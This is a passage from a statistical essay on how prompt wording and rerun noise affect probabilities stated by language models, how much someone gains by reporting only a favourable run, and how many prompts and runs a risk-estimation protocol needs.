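The protocol estimate is the average of all 12 answers, 17.3%. Its variance is 11.8/3 + 22.2/12 = 5.8, which gives a standard error (the standard deviation of the estimate) of 2.4 points.

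If these values of σ_P and σ_S were exact, 12 runs of one prompt would have given a standard error of 3.7 points, and unlimited runs would only have reduced it to 3.4. One run of each of 12 prompts would have given 1.7. That design can't separate the effect of wording from chance, but calculating the standard error of the average doesn't require separating them.

### How little a few prompts reveal about σ_P

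Three prompts are too few to establish that wording matters here. If wording had no effect (σ_P = 0), run noise alone would spread the three means at least this widely about 9% of the time.

The size of σ_P is even less certain. The table shows the range in which the true value could lie, as multiples of the estimate. It assumes that prompt effects are normally distributed and ignores run noise, which would widen the ranges.

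| Prompts in the pilot | 95% interval for σ_P |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.5 to 6.3 times the estimate |
| 5 | 0.6 to 2.9 times |
| 10 | 0.7 to 1.8 times |
| 20 | 0.8 to 1.5 times |

With five prompts, an estimate of 3.4 points would be compatible with a true value between 2 and 10 points. With three prompts, the upper limit is above 21 points. Running the same prompts more times would not help much, because the uncertainty comes from having so few prompts.

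The subtraction in step 3 can also produce a negative number when the prompt means happen to be closer together than run noise alone would normally make them. Analysts then usually set σ_P to zero. With three or five prompts, a result of zero is weak evidence that wording has no effect.

### Why benchmark percentages do not carry over

Someone who hasn't run a pilot study might borrow a figure from benchmark research. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) breaks down the variance of average benchmark scores, and wording looks almost irrelevant in some of the results.

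In a safety benchmark, three language models judged whether 141 chatbot responses were safe. The choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance of the average score, and the wording of the judges' prompt for less than 0.5%. In MMLU, a set of multiple-choice knowledge questions, the terms involving the prompt made up 2.7% of the variance, and accuracy ranged only from 83.9% to 85.3% across four versions of the instructions.

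These are shares of the variance of an average over many items. Shifts in opposite directions on different items largely cancel in such an average, as with the echo prompt in Schoenegger and colleagues' experiment. Messing's formula divides the variance of these prompt-by-item effects by the number of prompts times the number of items. It divides the variance of a general shift, which moves all the answers the same way, only by the number of prompts.

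Suppose that the general shift has a standard deviation of 0.5 points and the question-specific shift one of 5 points (both figures are invented). One reworded prompt then adds the following variance:

- To the average over 200 questions: 0.5² + 5²/200 = 0.375, a standard deviation of 0.6 points
- To the answer to one question: 0.5² + 5² = 25.25, a standard deviation of 5.0 points

σ_P for the hospital question includes both kinds of shift in full.

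The safety benchmark's combined score can be similarly misleading. Wording had little effect on the three judges' combined score, but the same rewording affected individual judges differently, and this interaction between wording and judge made up another 12.4% of the variance. A score from only one judge therefore includes the full effect of the wording on that judge.

The shares also depend on which prompts a researcher accepts. Messing excluded a fifth version of the MMLU instructions because it didn't ask for a letter answer, and many responses were cut off as a result. Counting those responses as wrong would have raised the prompt-related share from 2.7% to 70%.

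Results for individual questions look very different. In *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reworded the questions, which Messing had left unchanged, and checked whether each model answered every version correctly. For 37% of MMLU questions, the median model was right under some wordings and wrong under others. On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, the figure was 55%.

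Some of those changes could have been due to chance, so Faghih and colleagues also sampled five answers to each of seven wordings with four models. In 11 of 12 combinations of model and benchmark, answers to different wordings differed in correctness more often than repeated answers to the same wording. For the small model Qwen-3 8B on TruthfulQA, the rates were 17.2% across wordings and 6.6% within a wording. When answers are scored right or wrong, the chance that two answers differ in correctness is twice the variance. Sampling noise therefore accounted for 38% (6.6/17.2) of the variance within a question in that case, and wording accounted for the other 62%.

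Other studies report percentages that measure different things. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) attributes up to half of the variance in a model's correctness to typos, added characters, rewording and similar changes. It calculates this share from individual answers, so opposite shifts don't cancel, but it ran each version only once, so the share also includes run noise. Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, had 12 models list uses for a plastic bottle, with ten prompts and 100 runs of each. Prompts explained 36.4% of the variance in the ideas' originality but only 4.2% of the variance in their number. Reruns explained 10.6% and 33.7%, respectively.

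If two measurements of the same lists differ this much, a share from a multiple-choice test is a poor guide to a stated probability. Usable values can come only from a pilot on similar questions, with the same model and kinds of prompts.

### Errors that every answer shares

The variance formula describes how far a protocol estimate falls from μ, but μ itself can be wrong. Let b be the difference between μ and the true probability. This is the shared error, the part that all runs and prompts have in common. The expected squared error of the protocol estimate is

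b² + σ_P²/J + σ_S²/(JR)

The last two terms shrink towards zero as J grows, and b² stays the same.

The experiment by Yuan and colleagues provides evidence of error shared across runs, without relying on how the questions resolved. Besides writing the opposite of each forecasting question, they wrote larger sets of outcomes, exactly one of which must occur, so the probabilities in each set should add up to 100%. Averaging ten runs cut the squared error by 76% for pairs of opposites but by only 21% for the larger sets. If averaging ten runs removes nine-tenths of the error due to run noise, about three-quarters of the error for the larger sets would remain even with unlimited runs.

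Switching to several models removes only the errors that they do not share. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for probabilities on 568 resolved questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77. If k models have equally large errors and every pair has correlation ρ, the variance of their average error, as a fraction of one model's, is

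ρ + (1 − ρ)/k

With ρ = 0.77, three models leave 85% of the variance, and unlimited models would leave 77%.

That correlation overstates how many mistakes the models share, because Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, and all three models forecast the same outcomes. Two forecasters who both give a fair coin a 50% chance of heads have perfectly correlated errors, although neither has made a mistake. The average errors are easier to interpret. All three models overestimated how often the answer would be yes, by 11.8, 7.1 and 14.0 points, so the average of their forecasts was also 11 points too high. Some of the questions had resolved before the models' training ended, but that can't explain the bias, because knowing the outcomes would make a model look more accurate.

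*Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) studied newer models on 113 Metaculus questions. Forecasts from GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 were close to those from Gemini 3 Pro, while those from Grok 4 and a specially trained open model differed more. It then tested all 101 ways of dividing five forecasts among the five models, with at most three from any one. The best combination had two forecasts from the specially trained model and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4.

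Grok 4 was only the third most accurate model on its own, but replacing it lowered the team's score the most, by about 1.7 points on a scale where always saying 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. Replacing GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered the score by less than 0.1. The researchers chose the best team on the same questions they used to score it, and they regard the exact sizes of these drops as only indicative. But the result fits the wider literature. The review *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) concludes that a weaker forecaster with unrelated errors can add more than a stronger one that duplicates the rest.

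In *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026) found pairs of weaker forecasters that matched or beat the strongest one in 11 of 16 comparison groups, but larger teams were not consistently better. They learned each model's weight from past outcomes, which the hospital question doesn't have.

In some tasks, models share so much error that combining their answers reduces accuracy. In *Knowledge without Wisdom* (Hardy and Kim, 2026), 16 models rated the teaching in transcripts of primary school mathematics lessons, and they agreed more with one another than with trained human observers. Combining their ratings, either by requiring unanimity or by giving more weight to models with better benchmark scores, made the ratings match pupils' learning less closely. The choice of model and prompt reliably accounted for only 15% of the error. The models gave ratings rather than probabilities,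 but they had probably seen little relevant text on the subject, and the same may be true of attacks with AI systems that are only just becoming available.

### Agreement between answers is not certainty

It is tempting to treat the spread of a panel's answers as a measure of how uncertain the risk is. An identity that Aitchison and colleagues take from earlier work on combining predictions shows what the spread does measure:

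squared error of the average = average squared error of the answers − variance of the answers around their average

The company's five answers to the hospital question (12%, 18%, 20%, 25% and 31%) average 21.2%, with a variance of 41 squared points. If the true rate is 20%, the average is off by 1.2 points. If the true rate is 50%, it is off by 28.8 points. In both cases, the average's squared error is 41 squared points lower than that of a typical single answer. The spread therefore measures how much averaging reduced the squared error, but gives no information about the error that remains.

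By the same identity, averaging five identical answers gains nothing, whether they are all correct or all wrong. The simulated security experts described earlier disagreed far less than human experts did, so a reader who took their narrow range as the uncertainty about the risk would probably be far too confident.

Wide disagreement among models is also an unreliable warning sign. *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026) measured how much seven models' scores differed on the same corporate earnings calls. If the differences came from ambiguity in what the executives said, analysts and investors should also have disagreed more after the calls where the scores differed more. But the differences in scores did not predict any of the five measures of later disagreement.

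Asking each model for a range adds information about uncertainty, but the ranges tend to be too narrow. In *QuantSightBench* (2026), models forecast quantities and gave intervals that should have contained the right answer 90% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro's intervals contained it 79.1% of the time, the best result, and DeepSeek v3.2's did so 61.5% of the time.

A margin of error calculated from reruns is narrower still, because it covers only run noise. Messing simulated this with Chatbot Arena, where people compare the answers of two chatbots. One judge model with one prompt scored the comparisons, and Messing checked how often the usual 95% interval contained the average over all the judges and prompts in the study. It did reasonably well with 100 comparisons but succeeded only 78% of the time with 2,000, because the extra data narrowed the interval without moving its centre closer to that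 average.

### Mean, median or log-odds

The variance formula applies to the mean, but researchers also combine forecasts by taking the median or by averaging log-odds and converting the result back to a probability. The choice often matters little for estimates in the middle of the scale. In the test by Alur and colleagues, the mean and the median scored almost the same, and a trimmed mean, which drops the highest and lowest forecasts, did no better.

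It can matter a great deal for small probabilities. Suppose five runs estimate the chance of a much rarer event, such as an attack that shuts every hospital in a region, at 0.5%, 1%, 1%, 2% and 10%.

| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Mean | 2.9% |
| Average of the log-odds | 1.6% |
| Median | 1.0% |

The mean is almost three times the median, because the run that answered 10% supplies more than two-thirds of the total. The step from 1% to 10% is large in log-odds, but its influence on the log-odds average is limited. The median would stay at 1% even if the highest answer were 90%.

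Which rule is best depends on why the high answer occurred. If the model misread the question in that run, the median is the safest choice. If the model reads the evidence in several reasonable ways, and one in five of those readings gives a risk of 10%, the mean is correct. Those readings alone add 2 percentage points to the overall probability, and the median discards nearly all of that. For rare but severe harms, much of the risk may lie in such minority scenarios, which is a reason to prefer the mean after removing answers based on a demonstrable misreading of the question.

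Accuracy tests on ordinary forecasts offer little help in choosing the rule. If the true probability is 2%, forecasts of 1% and 2.9% have expected Brier scores that differ by about 0.00002, which is far too small to detect. Someone who chose the rule after seeing the five answers could therefore report anything from 1.0% to 2.9% without the data contradicting it.

### Pushing the average away from 50%

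Averages of forecasts are sometimes too close to 50%, and some researchers correct this by multiplying the log-odds of the average by a factor greater than one. Alur and colleagues used √3, a value proposed in earlier theoretical work. On the ForecastBench questions, this correction improved the Brier score of the ten-run mean from 0.1140 to 0.1076. Averaging the log-odds first and then applying the same factor gave 0.1085.

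Peng and colleagues describe two reasons earlier researchers have given for the correction. One is that forecasters compress the probability scale, so their answers are too moderate. The other is that each forecaster may hold different information, and an average doesn't add the pieces together.

Suppose two analysts both start at 50%, and each learns a separate fact that is three times as likely if the attack succeeds. Each moves to 75%, and so does their average, but the two facts together justify 90%. If they both start at 20%, each moves to 43%, and the two facts together justify 69%. Multiplying the average's log-odds by √3 would lower it to 38%, when it should rise. The correction for separate information should push the average away from the analysts' starting point, which isn't always 50%.

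Repeated runs of one model with the same briefing share the same information, so the argument from separate facts doesn't apply to them. It applies better when each run searches the web for itself, as in Alur and colleagues' experiment.

The correction can also make forecasts worse. When Yuan and colleagues applied the factor √3 to single GPT-5.1 forecasts, the Brier score worsened by 1.7%. A single forecast contains all of its run noise, and multiplying its log-odds by √3 triples the variance of that noise. Averaging forecasts before applying the factor reduces the noise, which may partly explain why the two experiments disagree, although they also used different systems and questions.

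The correction lowers small risks sharply, and would cut the mean in the table above from 2.9% to 0.23% and the median from 1.0% to 0.035%. It would lower an estimate of 20% for the hospital question to 8%. Alur and colleagues could check their correction against what happened, but no outcome of the hospital question would show whether 8% was a better estimate than 20%. Without similar questions with known outcomes, the uncorrected mean is easier to defend.

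### Values for the hospital question

The calculations below use σ_P = 5 points and σ_S = 7 points. Nobody has measured either value for the hospital question, so both are illustrations based on the experiments described earlier.

A σ_S of 7 points is near the low end of the estimates for systems that search the web, and above the figure for the more structured AuditForecast. A σ_P of 5 points is between the estimates from two experiments. Fluri and colleagues' paraphrases imply 6 points for GPT-4, and Schoenegger and colleagues' comparison of instructions gives 3 to 4 points after subtracting a run noise of 7 points. Both experiments used older models, and σ_P for a newer model could be above or below 5 points.

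With these values, one run of a randomly chosen prompt has a standard deviation of √(25 + 49) = 8.6 points around μ. If the company runs a randomly chosen prompt ten times and calculates a 95% margin from run noise alone, it gets ±4.3 points, and the interval contains μ only 57% of the time. If it runs the prompt 200 times, the margin shrinks to ±1 point, and the interval contains μ only 15% of the time.

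## How much can someone gain by reporting only a favourable run?

Averaging 20 runs of the hospital question largely cancels out their random errors. If the company instead publishes only the lowest of the 20 answers, a wider spread between runs gives it a more favourable result. With the illustrative values used above (σ_P = 5 points and σ_S = 7 points), the lowest of 20 reruns of one prompt falls about 13 points below the average, or about 16 points below if each run uses a different prompt.

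These figures come from a formula for the expected highest or lowest value among several random numbers. Researchers have also measured selection effects directly, on a chatbot leaderboard and in text labelling. Those experiments concern scores and labels, so the argument about stated probabilities relies mostly on the formula.

### The expected extreme of K answers

Suppose K answers are independent and follow a bell curve with average m and standard deviation σ. Each answer then equals m + σZ, where Z is a draw from a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with average 0 and standard deviation 1). The highest answer is m plus σ times the largest Z. If c_K is the expected largest value among K such draws, the expected highest answer is m + c_K σ. By symmetry, the expected lowest is m − c_K σ. The shopping gain, the expected distance between the selected answer and the average, is therefore

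shopping gain = c_K × σ

For two runs, c_K can be worked out by hand. The larger of two numbers equals their average plus half the gap between them. For two standard normal draws, the expected average is zero and the expected gap is 2/√π, or about 1.13, so c_2 is half of that, about 0.56. Larger values of K generally require numerical integration.

| Runs (K) | c_K | √(2 ln K) | Gain from reruns of one prompt (points) | Gain from one run of each of K prompts (points) |
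|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.18 | 3.9 | 4.9 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 1.79 | 8.1 | 10.0 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.15 | 10.8 | 13.2 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 2.45 | 13.1 | 16.1 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.03 | 17.6 | 21.6 |

The fourth column uses σ = 7 points, because reruns of one prompt differ only by run noise. The last column uses σ = 8.6 points, which combines run noise with the effect of the prompt. Someone can therefore get most of the gain by rerunning the same prompt without changing its wording.

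The company's five fictional answers have a standard deviation of 7.2 points, so the formula gives a gain of 8.4 points. The company and the campaigner shifted the figure by a similar amount, nine or ten points.

People can also select favourable runs without meaning to. Suppose an analyst accepts the first answer if it is below the model's average. If it is higher, the analyst assumes something went wrong, reruns the prompt and accepts the second answer whatever it is. Half the time, the analyst keeps a first answer that is on average 0.80σ too low. Otherwise, the analyst keeps the second answer, which is unbiased. The reported answer is therefore 0.40σ too low on average, or about 3 points, and takes an average of one and a half runs.

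### Why extra runs add so little

The chance that a standard normal draw exceeds z is roughly proportional to exp(−z²/2). The largest of K draws tends to lie near the level that about one draw in K exceeds, so solving exp(−z²/2) = 1/K gives z = √(2 ln K).

A short proof shows that c_K can never be larger than this. For any positive number t,

exp(t c_K) ≤ E[exp(t × largest Z)] ≤ K exp(t²/2)

The first inequality holds because the exponential curve bends upwards, so the average of the exponentials is at least the exponential of the average. The second holds because one term in a sum of positive numbers cannot exceed the whole sum, and each of the K terms has expectation exp(t²/2). Taking logarithms and dividing by t gives

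c_K ≤ (ln K)/t + t/2

The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2 ln K), where it equals √(2 ln K). The true values in the table are well below this bound for small K and approach it slowly as K grows.

Someone who reports only the most favourable run gains most from the first few reruns. With σ = 7, going from one run to five gains 8 points, while going from 20 to 100 gains only 4.5 more. Doubling the gain from 20 runs would take more than 6,000 runs. Lorenz and Fritz's GPT-5.1 panel cost about three cents per request, and at that price 20 runs would cost about 60 cents.

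### Where the formula fails

**Correlated answers.** The prompt effect that all runs of one prompt share gives the shopper nothing to choose between. If every pair of answers has correlation ρ, the gain shrinks to

c_K σ √(1 − ρ)

With the illustrative values, two runs of the same randomly chosen prompt have a correlation of 25/74, or 0.34, which reduces the gain from 16 points to 13. Five runs of each of four prompts would give a gain between 13 and 16 points.

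Averaging many runs doesn't prevent a company from reporting a favourable figure if it chooses the prompt after seeing the results. It could run each of 20 prompts hundreds of times and publish only the lowest of the 20 averages. Averaging would remove almost all the run noise, but the company would still gain 1.87 × 5, or about 9 points. It could truthfully describe its figure as the average of hundreds of runs and report a tiny margin of error.

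Answers near 0% or 100% have less room to vary on one side than on the other. A bell curve centred on 20%, with a spread of 8.6 points, puts the lowest of 20 answers at 4% and the highest at 36%. If the answers instead follow a bell curve in log-odds, with a spread of 0.54 (which matches 8.6 points near 20%), the lowest is about 8% and the highest about 41%. The campaigner then gains more by reporting the highest answer than the company gains by reporting the lowest.

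For a rare event with answers centred on 1%, the same spread in log-odds puts the lowest of 20 answers at 0.4% and the highest at 2.7%. Each party shifts the figure by less than two percentage points, but the campaigner's estimate is about seven times the company's. For small risks, it is better to apply c_K to the log-odds and convert the result back to a probability.

The formula can overestimate the highest answer when the answers fall into separate groups. In the earlier near-tie between "attempts" and "intrusions", about half the runs gave 7.5% and the others 60%. The formula puts the highest of 20 answers at 82%, although no run gives more than 60%.

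When a model makes occasional mistakes, the formula can overestimate or underestimate the gain. In the earlier example of a model that states 10% instead of 90% in one run out of 20, the answers average 86% and have a standard deviation of 17 points. Reporting the lower of two runs gains 4 points on average, but the formula gives 10. With 20 runs, there is a 64% chance that at least one contains the mistake, and reporting the lowest gains 47 points on average, but the formula gives 33.

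The formula assumes that someone looking for a favourable run draws prompts at random from the acceptable ones, so it doesn't cover a deliberate search for a leading prompt. A prompt that asks the model to reassure hospital managers, for example, shifts the average estimate, and choosing among runs adds to that shift.

Even without an obvious cue, someone can search for a favourable prompt in steps. Suppose each small edit to a prompt changes its long-run average by a random amount with a standard deviation of 3 points. Choosing the lowest of 20 separate edits of the original prompt gains 1.87 × 3, or about 6 points. If the company instead writes four edits, keeps the one with the lowest average, edits that one four more times, and continues for five rounds, it gains about 3 points per round, or 15 in total, from the same number of edits. This calculation ignores run noise, and real edits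 would eventually stop lowering the average or change the question, but the gain from a step-by-step search does not level off the way the table suggests.

### What a reader can correct

Suppose the company publishes 12%, and a reader knows from someone else's pilot that reruns of the prompt have a standard deviation of 7 points. If the company made only one run, 12% needs no correction. If the company discloses that 12% was the lowest of five runs, the reader can add back the expected gain of 8 points and estimate the average at 20%. The estimate rises to 25% if 12% was the lowest of 20 runs, and to 30% if it was the lowest of 100.

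A reader who doesn't know K cannot choose between these figures. But c_K grows slowly, which limits the possible gain. Even 1,000 runs would produce an expected gain of only 23 points, so an average far above 35% would be hard to reconcile with the published 12%, unless the company also searched for a leading prompt.

The correction is a poor substitute for the missing answers. Across sets of five runs, the lowest answer has a standard deviation of 4.7 points, while the average has a standard deviation of only 3.1. The reader also needs a good value for σ. If σ were 10 points instead of 7, the corrected figure for five runs would be 24% instead of 20%. The person choosing which run to report might also avoid the most extreme answer because it looks suspicious. The second-lowest of 20 runs is still about 10 points below the average, and a reader who assumed it was the lowest would overcorrect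 by 3 points.

If two people with opposite interests each report only their most favourable run, their biases can partly cancel. The midpoint between the company's 12% and the campaigner's 31% is 21.5%, close to the 21.2% average of all five answers. This works only if both make about the same number of runs. If the company made 100 and the campaigner five, the midpoint would be nearly 5 points too low.

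### Names for the practice

In statistics, p-hacking means trying different analyses until one gives a statistically significant result. Horton, Filippas and Manning apply the idea to prompts in *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*, a paper first circulated in 2023 that uses language models to imitate people in economic experiments. In the 2026 revision, they warn that it is easy to "prompt hack" such experiments by trying many prompts and reporting only the favourable results.

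They propose two remedies. The first is to show results under many variations of the prompt, as they did by translating one scenario into ten languages and changing the product on sale. The second is to publish the code, so that anyone can repeat the experiment for a few dollars. Readers can then check the final prompt, but they can't tell from the code how many others the researchers tried before it.

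Kosch and Feger (2025), in *Prompt-Hacking*, define prompt-hacking as strategically tweaking prompts to get desirable outputs. They trace the concern to two 2024 articles, one of their own and one by Meredith Ringel Morris. They also coin "PARKing" (Prompt Adjustments to Reach Known Outcomes) for systematically changing a prompt until the results fit an existing hypothesis. The step-by-step search described above is an example.

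Their paper is an opinion piece without measurements. They conclude that researchers should avoid language models for most data analysis. They argue in part that repeating an analysis can expose p-hacking, whereas a model's output changes from run to run. Single answers do vary, but the distribution of answers over many runs can be reproduced as long as the model stays the same, and readers need that distribution to judge whether 12% was typical.

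The term "prompt hacking" can cause confusion because in computer security it means tricking a model into ignoring its instructions. It also doesn't quite cover single-run shopping, which can be done just by sending the same prompt again.

### Selection on a chatbot leaderboard

The best-documented case of selective reporting comes from the Chatbot Arena leaderboard. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that some companies could privately test several versions of a model there and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 private versions before releasing its Llama 4 models.

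Choosing the best version is reasonable if the versions really differ, but its score is still likely to be too high because the top version has usually had some luck as well. To isolate the effect of luck, the researchers submitted two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, and four other models ranked between them.

The gap between the two scores is about what one would expect from the formula, though this is only one pair and the margins of error overlap. If the margins of roughly ±21 are 95% intervals, each score has a standard deviation of about 11 points, so two identical copies should differ by about 12 points on average.

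Messing uses the same formula to calculate how much a developer could gain by submitting 27 equally good versions and publishing the best score. He resampled 4,676 Arena matches and compared human votes with scoring by language models. The last column of the table is a projection for a model with 3,464 votes, the median number at launch on the live leaderboard.

| Scoring method | Gain in the sample (Elo points) | Projected gain with 3,464 votes |
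|---|---|---|
| One judge model, one prompt | 56 | 41 |
| Human votes | 45 | 10 |
| Average of three judge models and five prompts | 32 | 7 |

Elo points measure playing strength, as in chess. A player rated 56 points above its opponent wins about 58% of the time. Since c_27 is about 2.0, a gain of 56 points corresponds to a standard deviation of about 28.

Averaging over both judges and prompts cuts the gain from reporting only a favourable run by 43% in the sample. Averaging over only one of the two leaves a gain of 46 points, about the same as with human votes. Additional votes reduce the gain by more than three-quarters with human scoring, but by only about a quarter with a single judge and prompt, because their errors don't average out over more matches.

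### Conclusions reversed by the choice of model and prompt

Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, studied selection in social science, where researchers increasingly use language models to label texts. One of the study's 37 tasks was to label sentences from British party manifestos as economically left-wing or right-wing. A researcher could use these labels to test whether Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing positions than Labour ones. The study tested 2,361 such hypotheses with labels from 18 models and five to seven prompts per task, and compared the conclusions with those from reference labels, most of which came from people.

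At least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant difference for 94.4% of the hypotheses where the reference labels showed none. Where there was a real difference, at least one combination hid it in 98.1% of cases, and at least one produced a significant difference in the opposite direction in 68.3%. Someone using only the seven best models could still produce a false difference in 69.7% of cases and hide a real one in 68.1%.

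These figures describe what someone could find by deliberately searching for a favourable run. An honest researcher would be wrong much less often. With GPT-4o, the most reliable model in the study, the overall risk of a wrong conclusion was 31%.

The combinations' errors were far from independent. Each of the seven best models produced a false difference for roughly 27% of the hypotheses without a real one. If errors had been independent across the 35 or more combinations of model and prompt, at least one combination would have produced a false difference for almost every such hypothesis. The actual figure was 69.7%, about what four independent combinations would produce. Evidently, some hypotheses yield false differences with many of the combinations and others with almost none.

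Baumann and colleagues used temperature 0 and did not study reruns. Their results combine the choice of model with the choice of prompt, so they don't show how much someone restricted to one model could change the results by varying the prompt. A conclusion about significance can flip when a result barely crosses a threshold, so a high rate of reversals doesn't necessarily mean that the estimates changed much.

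Thresholds can matter for risk estimates too. Suppose a regulator requires an estimate below 10%, and answers to the hospital question average 20% with a standard deviation of 8.6 points. A single run has about a 12% chance of meeting the limit, but someone who makes 20 runs has a 93% chance of getting at least one that does. If the answers instead follow a bell curve in log-odds, the chances are 7% and 74%.

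### The closest evidence on forecasts

The leaderboard and labelling studies didn't test stated probabilities, but some of the forecasting experiments described earlier imply a gain from picking a favourable result. GPT-4's highest and lowest answers to Fluri and colleagues' four wordings differed by 13 points on average. Someone who picked the most favourable wording would have moved the forecast by half of that, or 6.5 points, averaged over upward and downward shifts. For GPT-3.5, the figure is 10.5 points. This calculation is valid whether or not the answers are normally distributed.

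For reruns of one prompt, the gain has to be calculated from the formula. AuditForecast's average standard deviation of 4.1 points with GPT-5.4 implies a gain of about 8 points from 20 runs. The spread of 10.5 points derived from Yuan and colleagues' Brier scores implies a gain of about 20 points from the same number of runs.

The higher figure probably overstates the gain on a typical question, because volatile questions have a large effect on a spread derived from Brier scores. In the earlier example of nine stable questions and one volatile one, the Brier method gives an estimated gain of 13 points from 20 runs, but the true average gain over the ten questions is 9. Someone who reports only the most favourable run and cares only about the volatile question can expect to move its answer by 37 points, if its answers are far enough from 0% or 100% to shift that much.

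## How many prompts and runs are enough?

A company that publishes an average of 20 runs can still lower its figure by carrying out the whole protocol 20 times and publishing the lowest average. Averages vary less than single answers, so this lowers the figure less than picking the lowest of 20 single answers would. A protocol has enough prompts and runs when this reduction stays below a tolerance chosen in advance.

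With the illustrative spreads for the hospital question (σ_P = 5 points and σ_S = 7 points) and five prompts with four runs each, a company that carries out the protocol 20 times and reports the most favorable result gains about 5 points. Cutting that gain to 1 point takes about 258 prompts with one run each. If the company can carry out the protocol only once, it gains nothing, however many prompts the protocol uses. The number of prompts needed therefore depends mainly on how many repetitions can be prevented.

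### Choosing a tolerance

Let K be the number of times someone carries out the whole protocol before deciding which result to publish. The results are averages of many answers, so they roughly follow a bell curve, and the formula for single runs applies with the protocol's standard error in place of σ:

shopping gain = c_K × standard error

The protocol is large enough if this is no more than the tolerance t.

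A tolerance of 1 point is strict for a single estimate near 20%, but less so for an estimate that feeds into a larger calculation. In a risk model that multiplies the probabilities of five steps, each 80%, lowering every step by 1 point reduces the attacker's overall chance of success from 32.8% to 30.8%.

The distance to a legal limit can matter more than the gain. Suppose the regulator's limit is again 10%, and the company uses five prompts with four runs each. If the model's answers average 20%, the 20 runs have about one chance in 400 of producing a result below the limit. If the answers average 12%, the chance is above 99%. Reducing that chance to 5% would take about 145 prompts with one run each.

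A tolerance in percentage points is too loose for small risks, because a gain of 1 point could double an estimate of 1%. A tolerance of 0.1 in log-odds would let that estimate rise only to about 1.1%. Near 20%, the illustrative spreads correspond to 0.31 and 0.44 in log-odds. Suppose a rare event had the same log-odds spreads. Holding the gain from 20 executions to 0.1 would then take about 101 prompts with one run each if the protocol averages log-odds, or about 117 if it averages probabilities.

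### The required numbers

Substituting the standard error into the criterion and solving for the number of prompts gives

J = c_K² (σ_P² + σ_S²/R) / t²

This assumes that each execution draws new prompts. If every execution has to use the same prompts, only run noise differs between executions, and the total number of runs needed is

J × R = c_K² σ_S² / t²

The table applies both formulas with σ_P = 5 and σ_S = 7, rounded to the nearest whole number.

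| Tolerance (points) | Executions (K) | New prompts, one run each | New prompts, four runs each | Total runs with fixed prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 11 | 6 | 7 |
| 3 | 20 | 29 | 14 | 19 |
| 3 | 100 | 52 | 26 | 34 |
| 2 | 5 | 25 | 13 | 17 |
| 2 | 20 | 65 | 32 | 43 |
| 2 | 100 | 116 | 59 | 77 |
| 1 | 5 | 100 | 50 | 66 |
| 1 | 20 | 258 | 130 | 171 |
| 1 | 100 | 465 | 234 | 308 |

Halving the tolerance quadruples the requirement, because the standard error falls only with the square root of the number of prompts.

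The spreads matter as much as the tolerance. The next table keeps the tolerance at 1 point and K at 20.

| σ_P | σ_S | New prompts, one run each | New prompts, four runs each | Total runs with fixed prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 87 | 45 | 56 |
| 5 | 7 | 258 | 130 | 171 |
| 5 | 10.5 | 472 | 183 | 384 |
| 5 | 20 | 1,482 | 436 | 1,395 |
| 8 | 4 | 279 | 237 | 56 |

A run spread of 4 points is close to what *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* measured, and 10.5 points is derived from the Brier scores of Yuan and colleagues. Their figures for prediction-market questions imply a spread of up to 20 points. In the last row, most of the variation comes from the prompts, so running each one four times instead of once barely reduces the number of prompts needed.

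### Preventing repetitions

Lorenz and Fritz paid roughly three cents a run for GPT-5.1. At that price, a protocol of 258 runs would cost less than $8, and carrying it out 20 times would cost about $155. A large protocol makes shopping more expensive, but a company with a product to sell could easily afford it.

Limiting K is more effective. For any tolerance, reducing K from 100 to 20 cuts the required number of prompts by 45%, and reducing it from 20 to 2 cuts the remaining number by 91%. At K = 1 there is nothing to select from, so even a single run of a single prompt has no shopping gain. Ensuring that K = 1 requires an enforced commitment to one execution, because K is unknown if nobody can check the number of executions.

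Fixing the prompts in advance is a partial substitute. With 20 executions and a tolerance of 1 point, it lowers the requirement from 258 runs to 171. The company could make those 171 runs with only five prompts, about 34 runs each. But this works only if the company did not choose the five prompts because they gave low answers.

Five fixed prompts also leave a large chance error. Even with 171 runs, the standard error around μ is 2.3 points, because the five prompts may happen to give unusually high or low estimates. An honest company with K = 1 therefore still needs many prompts to get an accurate estimate. With five prompts and four runs each, its 95% margin of error is ±5.3 points. Reducing that to ±2 points takes about 71 prompts with one run each.

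A 95% margin of error is 1.96 standard errors, and c_25 is 1.97, so the margin nearly equals the expected shopping gain from 25 executions with new prompts. If the margin includes the variation between prompts, a reader who sees "20%, plus or minus 5 points" can take the 5 points as a rough estimate of that gain.

### How many runs per prompt

If preparing prompts takes no effort, the best design is to run each prompt once. For a fixed total number of runs, σ_S²/(JR) stays the same however the runs are divided among prompts, while σ_P²/J shrinks with every additional prompt.

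In practice, someone has to write each prompt and check that it asks the same question. Let c_prompt be the cost of preparing a prompt and c_run the cost of a run. The total cost is J(c_prompt + R c_run), and the variance is (σ_P² + σ_S²/R)/J. Multiplying the two makes J cancel:

cost × variance = σ_P² c_prompt + σ_S² c_run + σ_P² c_run R + σ_S² c_prompt/R

A smaller product means a lower cost for the same precision. Only the last two terms depend on R. One grows with R and the other shrinks, and their sum is smallest when they are equal, which gives

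R = √(σ_S² c_prompt / (σ_P² c_run))

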